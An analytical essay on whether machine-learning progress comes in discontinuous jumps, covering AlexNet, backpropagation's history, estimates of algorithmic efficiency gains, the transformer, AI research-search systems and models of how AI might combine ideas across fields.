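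AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet's 2012 result with the two earlier contests. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, a fall of 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, while every other team in 2012 got at least 25% wrong. At the earlier pace, a fall of 9.4 points would have taken about four years instead of one, so the discontinuity is three years. But an error rate can't keep falling in a straight line, because it can't go below zero. The discontinuity is four years if the trend is in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is in the reciprocal. All three figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and close to the roughly five-year discontinuity for image generation in 2020.

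The best error rate fell by about 9% between the first two ImageNet contests, though two contests are a weak basis for a trend. AlexNet mattered more for the trend it began than for its own jump. From 2012 to 2015, the best error rate fell by about 40% a year, to 3.6%, which is below the 5.1% error rate of the better human annotator in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

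### Backpropagation before 1986

LeCun's network and AlexNet both learned by *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each parameter contributes to the error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight, w₁, and then by a second weight, w₂. With an input of 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the first layer produces 6 and the second produces 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. Multiplying −4 by the first layer's result, 6, gives the slope for w₂, −24. Multiplying −4 by w₂ gives the slope for the first layer's result, −2, and multiplying that by the input gives the slope for w₁, −4. Subtracting a hundredth of each slope from its weight changes w₁ to 3.04 and w₂ to 0.74, which raises the output to about 4.5 and lowers the error to about 0.25. Each layer reuses the result from the layer after it, so a single backward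 pass gives every slope. Testing AlexNet's parameters one at a time would have taken about 60 million runs for each adjustment.

Control engineers had backpropagation about 25 years before it became popular in machine learning. Henry Kelley used it in 1960 to find the best flight paths, and Arthur Bryson published a similar method the following year. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki working on numerical computing, described a general version for computer programs, which he used to track how rounding errors add up. Paul Werbos developed it again in a 1974 thesis and later applied it to neural networks, and David Parker and LeCun each published versions in 1985. The method spread after David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that networks trained with it learned useful features.

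This looks like a knowledge overhang, lasting 16 years if it began with Linnainmaa and 26 if it began with Kelley. The repeated discoveries show that researchers in these fields read little of one another's work. They also show that people who needed the method could work it out themselves, which limits how much a better search would have helped.

Adopting backpropagation sooner might not have changed much either. *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, by gwern, argues that even having it in the 1950s would have made little difference, because there were hardly any networks worth training with it. The essay also mentions that researchers introduced residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers, in the 1980s to no effect and reinvented them in 2015. The argument may go a little too far, because the networks of 1986 were small enough for older computers. An earlier start could have kept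 more people working on neural networks through the 1970s, though it would not have produced AlexNet.

### Was the overhang one of hardware?

AlexNet's training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about 10¹² a second, so in principle it could have trained AlexNet in about six days. In that narrow sense, fast enough hardware existed 15 years before AlexNet.

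But nobody in 1997 had ImageNet or knew the right training techniques. AlexNet also used dropout, a new technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't just memorise the examples. Finding such techniques takes many failed attempts, and no one would have lent researchers a supercomputer for those attempts without an earlier success. According to gwern, researchers could get past this problem only when computing became so cheap that they could afford the failures with almost no funding. If they had known the techniques from the start, abilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s.

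The methods with the most potential can look the worst on small computers. A program with hand-built knowledge of edges and shapes beats a general learner that has seen few pictures, and the general learner then loses its funding. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, took over because it benefited most from large datasets and better computers, not because of a major intellectual advance. They add that AI research had been organised around benchmarks since the late 1980s, which gave clear signals of progress. Without a contest like ImageNet, AlexNet's lead would have been much easier to dispute.

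The dates support the view that researchers had mostly been waiting for data and cheap computing. AlexNet appeared in 2012, 23 years after LeCun's digit reader but only three after ImageNet and about five after Nvidia made its graphics chips easy to program for general calculation. Someone who had read all the relevant research by 2009 might have reached the same result two or three years sooner.

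### Measuring progress in compute

The best systems approach a perfect score in contests like ImageNet within a few years. To follow progress for longer, researchers estimate how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same performance. If one model needs 10²⁴ calculations to reach a certain score, and a model released a year later needs 2 × 10²³, the compute required has fallen by a factor of five.

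Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separates them. (Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, is not the Jonathan Ho known for diffusion models.) The paper first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores about 50% when the two are equal. Fitting these numbers to 1,324 scores makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) is at 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) is at 2.65.

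They then assume that

C = k × log F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compare models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. The average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

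This figure depends heavily on k, and each LLaMA family contributes only four models. The first two families give savings of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third gives twentyfold. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

On this scale, capability rose by 0.352 a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar change on a related index and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Ho and Andrew Berg separately treat the switch to reasoning models as equivalent to ten times the training compute. That is 1.3 years of progress if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or about two years if it falls threefold, so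 even this well-known change was a small jump.

AI companies have better data than outsiders and seldom share it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the 10²⁶ figure covers all of training, including the later stages. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

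If outsiders have overestimated the compute, they have probably underestimated the methods, since the same abilities took fewer calculations. But a limit on compute doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not be typical.

### A few ideas that grow with scale

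A several-fold yearly drop in compute requirements could come from hundreds of small improvements or a few large ones. To find out which, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations saved less than a factor of 1.5. Their separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but together they made the modern design only 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, because some of their effects overlap. An earlier study led by Anson Ho had estimated the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

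Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by looking at larger scales. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute of a large 2023 model gives this breakdown:

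| Change | Compute saving in 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply. The second change corrected a mistake about how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, advised using most of it for larger models. In 2022 a group at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The two recommendations differ little for small models, so small experiments had barely revealed the error.

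Neither change depended on a distant field in any obvious way. The transformer's central idea, attention, came from earlier work on machine translation, and the Chinchilla result came from more careful measurement.

Whether the transformer counts as a substantial discontinuity depends on the rate of progress without it. In the earlier study, it accounted for a factor of 60 at the scale of 2017, out of a total of 22,000. That leaves a factor of about 370 over 11 years, or 1.7 a year, which makes the transformer equal to about eight years of progress. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, everything else contributed a factor of only about 9.5 over the same period, or 1.2 a year, which makes the transformer equal to about 20 years. It could therefore be above or below the ten-year threshold, but it is still the largest well-measured jump in machine learning.

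### Small tests and forecasts

An idea whose benefit grows with scale is hard to recognise early. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of an idea that saves only about 10% in a model trained with 10²⁰ calculations but a factor of four at 10²⁵. A researcher who tried it on the small model might reasonably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher who combined two published ideas and tested them only on a small model could then wrongly conclude that the combination had failed.

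FlashAttention was easy to test, but for a new network design or training method, a cheap test may give the wrong result and a reliable one may be expensive.

Because some ideas save more compute at larger scales, forecasts based on past savings also depend on how fast compute grows. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. An old idea whose benefit grows with compute will therefore seem to bring new algorithmic progress every year, even if nobody invents anything. They illustrate this with *mixture-of-experts* models, transformers that use only some of their parts for each token. Successive models of this kind, each trained with more compute than the last, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over the LSTM, while staying twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The apparent yearly gain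 would end if compute stopped growing.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small in the figures AI companies probably use, because those figures compare each model with the one before. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next, and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model. The new methods appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. If the company instead tests the new methods with the first year's compute, and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the factor is 2.5. These numbers are also invented, and only the companies could supply real ones.

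### How far the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures in this table:

| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year |
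|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Anson Ho's earlier study | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models up to 2025 | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The model that matches last year's best with the least training compute may depend heavily on that earlier model. In *distillation*, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train BERT first. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post objects that its high figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought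 to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model would look efficient compared with those two.

Better data may also explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3's advantage on benchmarks therefore comes partly from training on similar material. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested changes in models and data from 2019 to 2025 and found that the data contributed more. They caution against dismissing the work on models, and a small test like theirs would miss benefits that appear only at scale.

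Gundlach and colleagues leave data out of their total. They put its contribution at no more than a factor of three, but they measured how well models predict ordinary text. Data chosen to teach mathematics or programming could raise benchmark scores much more. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than ideas that need large scale to work.

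The estimate for the transformer is also uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations, so the result for large models extrapolates the trend to about 100,000 times as much computation. An earlier version of the paper gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, twice the current figure. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap further.

A jump may also be under way now. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the *perplexity* of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. A model that on average gives the right next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The test used OpenAI's own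 code, so the change may be smaller for other kinds of text, and the curve alone doesn't show how much of the change came from new methods rather than better data or more compute. If the new rate continued for about 20 months, it would add up to a discontinuity of ten years.

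## Whether AI systems could release many advances at once

The transformer, the largest well-measured jump in machine learning, came from inside the field. Some people expect a larger jump from AI systems that have read the literature of every field and can combine what specialists have missed. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Published work contains many useful combinations for machine learning that nobody has tried.
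2. AI systems can find them.
3. Researchers can test them cheaply.
4. The ability to find them arrives abruptly.
5. The gains add up to a large jump.

If AI systems gradually became able to combine ideas from distant fields, the same advances would come over many years as part of an ordinary acceleration in research. If testing were slow, even a system that found every useful combination would produce many good ideas but few results.

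### Whether good combinations remain

FlashAttention and the simple loss for diffusion models both came years after someone could have found them, so good combinations do sometimes go unused in machine learning. Specialists in mathematics have missed them too. *it's in the literature*, an essay about AI's recent mathematical results, describes how Thomas Royen, a retired pharmaceutical statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, a famous unsolved problem, by combining two or so formulas that were quite standard in his industry. The people working on the problem didn't know the formulas and had expected a proof to need very difficult geometry.

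The essay suggests that language models could fill large numbers of such gaps, but that this probably won't work as well in other sciences.

Much more money also depends on machine learning than on a neglected area of mathematics. Cutting the cost of a $100 million training run by a tenth saves $10 million, so companies have a strong reason to look for such savings. Nobody knows how many useful combinations of ideas they have missed, but those that remain are probably hard for people in the field to notice or expensive to test.

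### What AI research systems have found

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes and tests its own ideas for machine learning. In each round it picks some of its earlier designs, looks up related advice from published papers, writes a new program and runs it. It stores an analysis of the result for later rounds.

The researchers asked the system to improve DeltaNet, a language model design that uses linear attention. It produced 1,350 candidates in 1,773 rounds, and 105 designs beat DeltaNet when tested with 340 million parameters. They then trained five of these with 1.3 billion parameters. The five designs' average benchmark scores were between 0.07 and 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet's 51.04. Mamba-2, the best human-made design in the comparison, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

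This was mostly local search. The system's advice came from about 100 papers on linear attention, state-space models and efficient transformers, which are all close to DeltaNet. According to the group's analysis, 51.7% of all designs came from this advice, 38.2% came from the system's own earlier experiments, and 10.1% were novel. Only about seven of the 105 successful designs (6.6%) were novel, so novel designs succeeded about 4% of the time, compared with 6% for the rest. The system had no papers from neuroscience or control theory, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped.

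Xu and colleagues also used the system to look for better methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. They gave it ten recent papers on closely related methods. After 300 rounds, ten new methods beat the standard one on a model with 4 billion parameters. On a model with 14 billion, only three gave significant improvements in every subject tested. The best raised the score on one mathematics competition from 20% to about 32%.

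A third search, for ways to clean training text, raised a model's average score from 40.17 to 44.13. The score with DCLM, an existing dataset, was 42.42. The system's method was to remove duplicates, stray web-page code and similar clutter, which is useful but doesn't draw on a distant field.

AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, works in a similar way. Xu and colleagues credit it with improving a 56-year-old method for multiplying matrices, advancing more than 50 open mathematical problems and speeding up code for FlashAttention. They add that such systems usually change a single function or a short piece of code at a time and get a score immediately. The underlying language model may have supplied something useful from another subject, but the search made small changes to programs that already worked.

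Two trials compared research ideas from AI with ideas from people. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated those from a language model as more novel than the experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. After that work, scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

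Those ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may produce better ones. The trials also measured how novel reviewers found the ideas, not how distant their sources were. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a stock of untried combinations by how promising it looks on paper.

Researchers disagree about whether language models combine distant fields without special help. Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026), in *Discovery by Dreaming*, conclude that today's models don't. Their program puts stored findings from different sciences side by side and prompts a language model to connect them. It found links that a search for similar texts had missed. The links passed as genuine for all five pairs of fields, but for at most one in five when the researchers scrambled the pairs.

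Five pairs is a very small sample, and the result is barely significant. When Zahn and colleagues further trained three language models to do the same thing, a matched comparison showed no clear benefit. The unit distance proof is stronger evidence on the other side, since a general-purpose model applied number theory to a geometry problem on its own.

### When AI favours nearby combinations

Economists have modelled what better search would do to the pace of discovery. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, a combination can contain any number of ideas, so a researcher who can reach 10 ideas has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. With 20 ideas there are more than a million. Most are useless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. The number of new discoveries is proportional to

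(Z^θ − 1)/θ,

where Z is the number of possible combinations and θ measures how well researchers can search them.

When θ is close to 0, researchers can only search locally, by changing one part of a known combination at a time. Doubling the number of ideas then doubles the number of discoveries. With θ at 0.1, the formula gives a value of 10 for 10 ideas and 30 for 20 ideas, so doubling the number of ideas triples the number of discoveries.

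AI could help by improving search. A better search engine raises φ, the measure of how much knowledge each researcher can reach, and this permanently raises growth. If the population grows by 1% a year and researchers never duplicate one another's work, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2% to 2.5% a year.

An AI system that predicts which combinations will work raises θ instead. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ later falls back towards 0, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any method to search. Under this assumption, discoveries come faster for a while, and then growth returns to its old rate. If θ stayed even slightly above 0, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Because the decline in θ is an assumption, the model can't be used to predict which of these will happen.

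Even a good searcher may look mainly at nearby ideas if those pay better. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. AI improves the odds most for distant combinations, the riskier but more rewarding kind. In their baseline simulation, the success rate at distance d is proportional to

e^(−d/(1 + 2α)),

where α is the share of research tasks that AI performs. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the success rate by about 1.6 at distance 1 and by 2.7 at distance 2.

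But competitors have AI too, so new products arrive faster and a successful firm has less time to profit before another displaces it. Distant combinations make this worse because they open up more possibilities for rivals than near ones do. In the baseline simulation, firms try increasingly distant combinations until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then start choosing nearer ones. In another version, where distant successes bring larger gains but also help rivals more, this shift starts at about 25%. Knowledge growth speeds up until AI performs about 70% of tasks, because discoveries become frequent enough to make up for being smaller, and then it slows.

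Firms in the model retreat from distant work as automation increases only if successes there create extra opportunities for rivals. AI companies resemble these firms if competitors can quickly build on their most original work, but a company that could keep its methods secret would have less reason to retreat.

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) finds nearly the opposite pattern. In its model, AI is reliable only between points that people already know. If researchers have tested a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg, for example, AI can predict its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. When AI's range is very short, scientists ignore it. When the range is moderate, they may choose less ambitious projects so that their results fall where AI can use them. They become more ambitious only when the range is long.

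In one model, AI encourages distant research first and nearby research later, while in the other it does roughly the reverse. The results differ because the models leave out different things, as Gans focuses on how people use scientific results and Bazzichi and colleagues focus on competition between firms.

The evidence is also mixed. Hao and colleagues found that the range of topics narrowed as scientists adopted AI. But Bazzichi and colleagues also cite work by Hill and Stein on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on other proteins. Other work they cite found that AI helped drug development most for drugs of medium novelty. An AI system may therefore lead researchers into neglected areas if it supplies information they lacked there, but not simply by making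 them faster.

### Checking a proof and testing a training method

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof written in Lean is valid, so an AI system can make many bad guesses with little harm. According to a reader's comment on *it's in the literature*, Tudor Achim, the head of the AI company Harmonic, says its model generates many approaches to a mathematical problem, most of them wrong, and a program that checks proofs discards the failures.

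No program can check a new training method the way Lean checks a proof. Researchers have to train one model with the method and another without it, and the difference in performance may be due to chance. The method may also interfere with other improvements, or work only at some scales.

*ASI-Evolve* gives an idea of how much compute testing requires. Its first test trained a model with about 20 million parameters on a billion tokens, and its largest trained one with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, the largest test took about 8 × 10²⁰ calculations. That is about 6,500 times as many as the first test, but less than a ten-thousandth of a training run of 10²⁵ calculations.

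Suppose an AI system suggests 10,000 methods and 100 of them work. A small test passes 80 of those 100, but also passes 5% of the 9,900 that don't work, or 495. Only about one in seven of the 575 methods that pass is good. If each of the 575 then needs a test 6,500 times as large as the first, these larger tests take about 370 times as much compute as all 10,000 small ones. Xu and colleagues used an intermediate test to reduce the compute needed, but every additional test can also discard good methods.

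Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how bottlenecks limit progress. Research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Suppose AI could do half of the tasks perfectly and for free. If no task could make up for another at all, a fixed budget would then buy twice as much progress. With a milder bottleneck (−1 on Jones's measure of strength), it would buy four times as much. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the budget would buy 10 times as much progress in the first case and 100 times as much in the second.

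Making AI better at tasks it already does has a smaller effect. In this model, if machines account for 30% of research spending, making them 10% better speeds up progress by only about 3%. The machines' share of spending also shrinks as they improve, because money moves to the tasks that remain difficult.

In machine learning, AI can write the code for an experiment, start it and analyse the results, so people may soon do little of the testing. Experiments still need compute, however, and they compete for chips with training new models and serving paying customers.

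### Suddenly or by degrees

Language models get better at predicting text fairly smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Combining ideas from papers in two disciplines could be one of these abilities. A weak model might produce nothing useful, and the first model to succeed might as easily produce five good ideas as one. A model trained on every subject might also become useful in others soon after it becomes useful in one. Once it can change a transformer's code to make training more stable, it may soon be able to use an idea from neuroscience to do the same.

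A model's success rate can rise quickly even if every underlying skill improves slowly. Suppose that combining two fields takes five steps, from noticing a link to writing code that works, and a mistake in any step makes the attempt fail. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in about 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 59%.

Paul Christiano, who works on making advanced AI safe, argues that people usually build a slightly worse version of a valuable technology first, because it is easier to build and almost as useful. Competition makes this more likely, because companies seldom ignore an obvious way to make money. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's main prediction is that world output will double over four years before it ever doubles in a single year, but he still gives a fast transition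 to very powerful AI a chance of about one in three.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such a transition could be sudden, agrees that a slightly worse version usually exists but disputes that it has nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but being close was not enough. Chimpanzees have, by Yudkowsky's rough estimate, at least 95% of the biological machinery of a human brain, but they have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

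Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, whereas engineers try to make AI useful at every stage. AI Impacts makes the same objection to arguments from human evolution. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case shows that a small change in design can bring a wide range of abilities at once.

Whether AI systems release many advances at once by combining ideas may depend on how hard the results are to check. Where checking is easy, a model that succeeds in 3% of attempts is already valuable, because 10,000 attempts give about 300 good results. Later models would then add to a stream of discoveries that had already begun. For example, AI solved much easier Erdős problems before it settled the unit distance problem in May 2026.

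If checking each suggestion takes an expensive experiment, a weak model is hardly worth using, and a model's value could rise steeply once most of its suggestions work. This fits Yudkowsky's view better. But the expense that delays the first useful model also slows later advances, because researchers still have to test the suggestions. An abrupt gain in the ability to find ideas could therefore lead to a fairly slow release of advances.

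AI Impacts considers a related way a jump could happen. To replace a person, a system needs at least a minimum level of every necessary skill, and by the time it acquires the last one, it may be far better than people at the others. For example, if an AI system knew the literature of every field but couldn't run experiments, learning to run them might make all its knowledge useful at once. However, people can usually supply the missing skill in the meantime. Researchers can already ask a model for ideas and test them themselves, so they will find some of the best combinations before a system can do both.

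### How much the advances would add up to

Suppose there are 10,000 untried combinations that might help machine learning, one in 100 works, and each success makes training 2% more efficient. The 100 successes multiply to 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2. If researchers can test 500 combinations a year, this sevenfold gain takes 20 years, or about 10% a year. If they can test 5,000 a year, it takes two years, and efficiency rises about 2.7-fold a year from these combinations alone.

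These numbers are invented, but they can be compared with real rates of progress. One estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability already falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold gain released in an afternoon would be a discontinuity of only about 1.1 years of ordinary progress. At 2.1-fold a year, the slowest of the earlier estimates, it would be 2.7 years.

The table changes one assumption at a time and uses the sixfold rate throughout:

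| Change | Total gain | Years of ordinary progress | Time at 500 tests a year | Time at 5,000 tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2-fold | 1.1 | 20 years | 2 years |
| Only one in 1,000 works | 1.2-fold | 0.1 | 20 years | 2 years |
| The gains partly overlap | 3.8-fold | 0.7 | 20 years | 2 years |
| AI picks the best 2,000 to test | 4.9-fold | 0.9 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Each gain also makes tests cheaper | 7.2-fold | 1.1 | 9 years | 11 months |
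| Each success gains 10% | 13,800-fold | 5.3 | 20 years | 2 years |
| There are 100,000 combinations | 400 million-fold | 11 | 200 years | 20 years |

The row on overlap shows the result if the gains overlap as much as they did in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, where overlap removed about a third of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Some overlap is likely, because two methods may remove the same waste.

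The next row assumes that AI can rank the combinations well enough for 80 of the 100 successes to be among the top 2,000. Researchers who test only those 2,000 miss the other 20 successes but finish five times as fast. Good prediction can therefore replace much of the testing, which is the best reason to expect AI to speed up advances even if compute doesn't grow.

Each success makes all later experiments 2% cheaper, which creates a feedback loop. The loop cuts the time by more than half but ends when the combinations run out. People often call such loops *recursive self-improvement*. Two researchers write in a note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that very different definitions of the term have caused a lot of confusion. AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate events, so anyone forecasting a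 jump needs a reason to expect this loop to be unusual.

Only the last row passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Even then, 5,000 tests a year would spread the 11 years of extra progress over 20 years, making progress about one and a half times as fast as usual. Fitting the extra progress into two years would require 50,000 tests a year. A jump of exactly ten years would need about 900 successes of 2% each at the sixfold rate, or about 375 at the 2.1-fold rate.

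Assuming equal gains of 2% leaves out a single very large success, the possibility that matters most for a sudden jump. Gundlach and colleagues credit the change from the LSTM to the transformer with a 352-fold saving, which equals almost 300 successes of 2%, or 3.3 years of progress at the sixfold rate. One more idea of that size among the 10,000 would do more than the other 100 successes combined. But much of the transformer's advantage appears only at large scale, so a small test might rank such an idea no higher than hundreds of mediocre ones.
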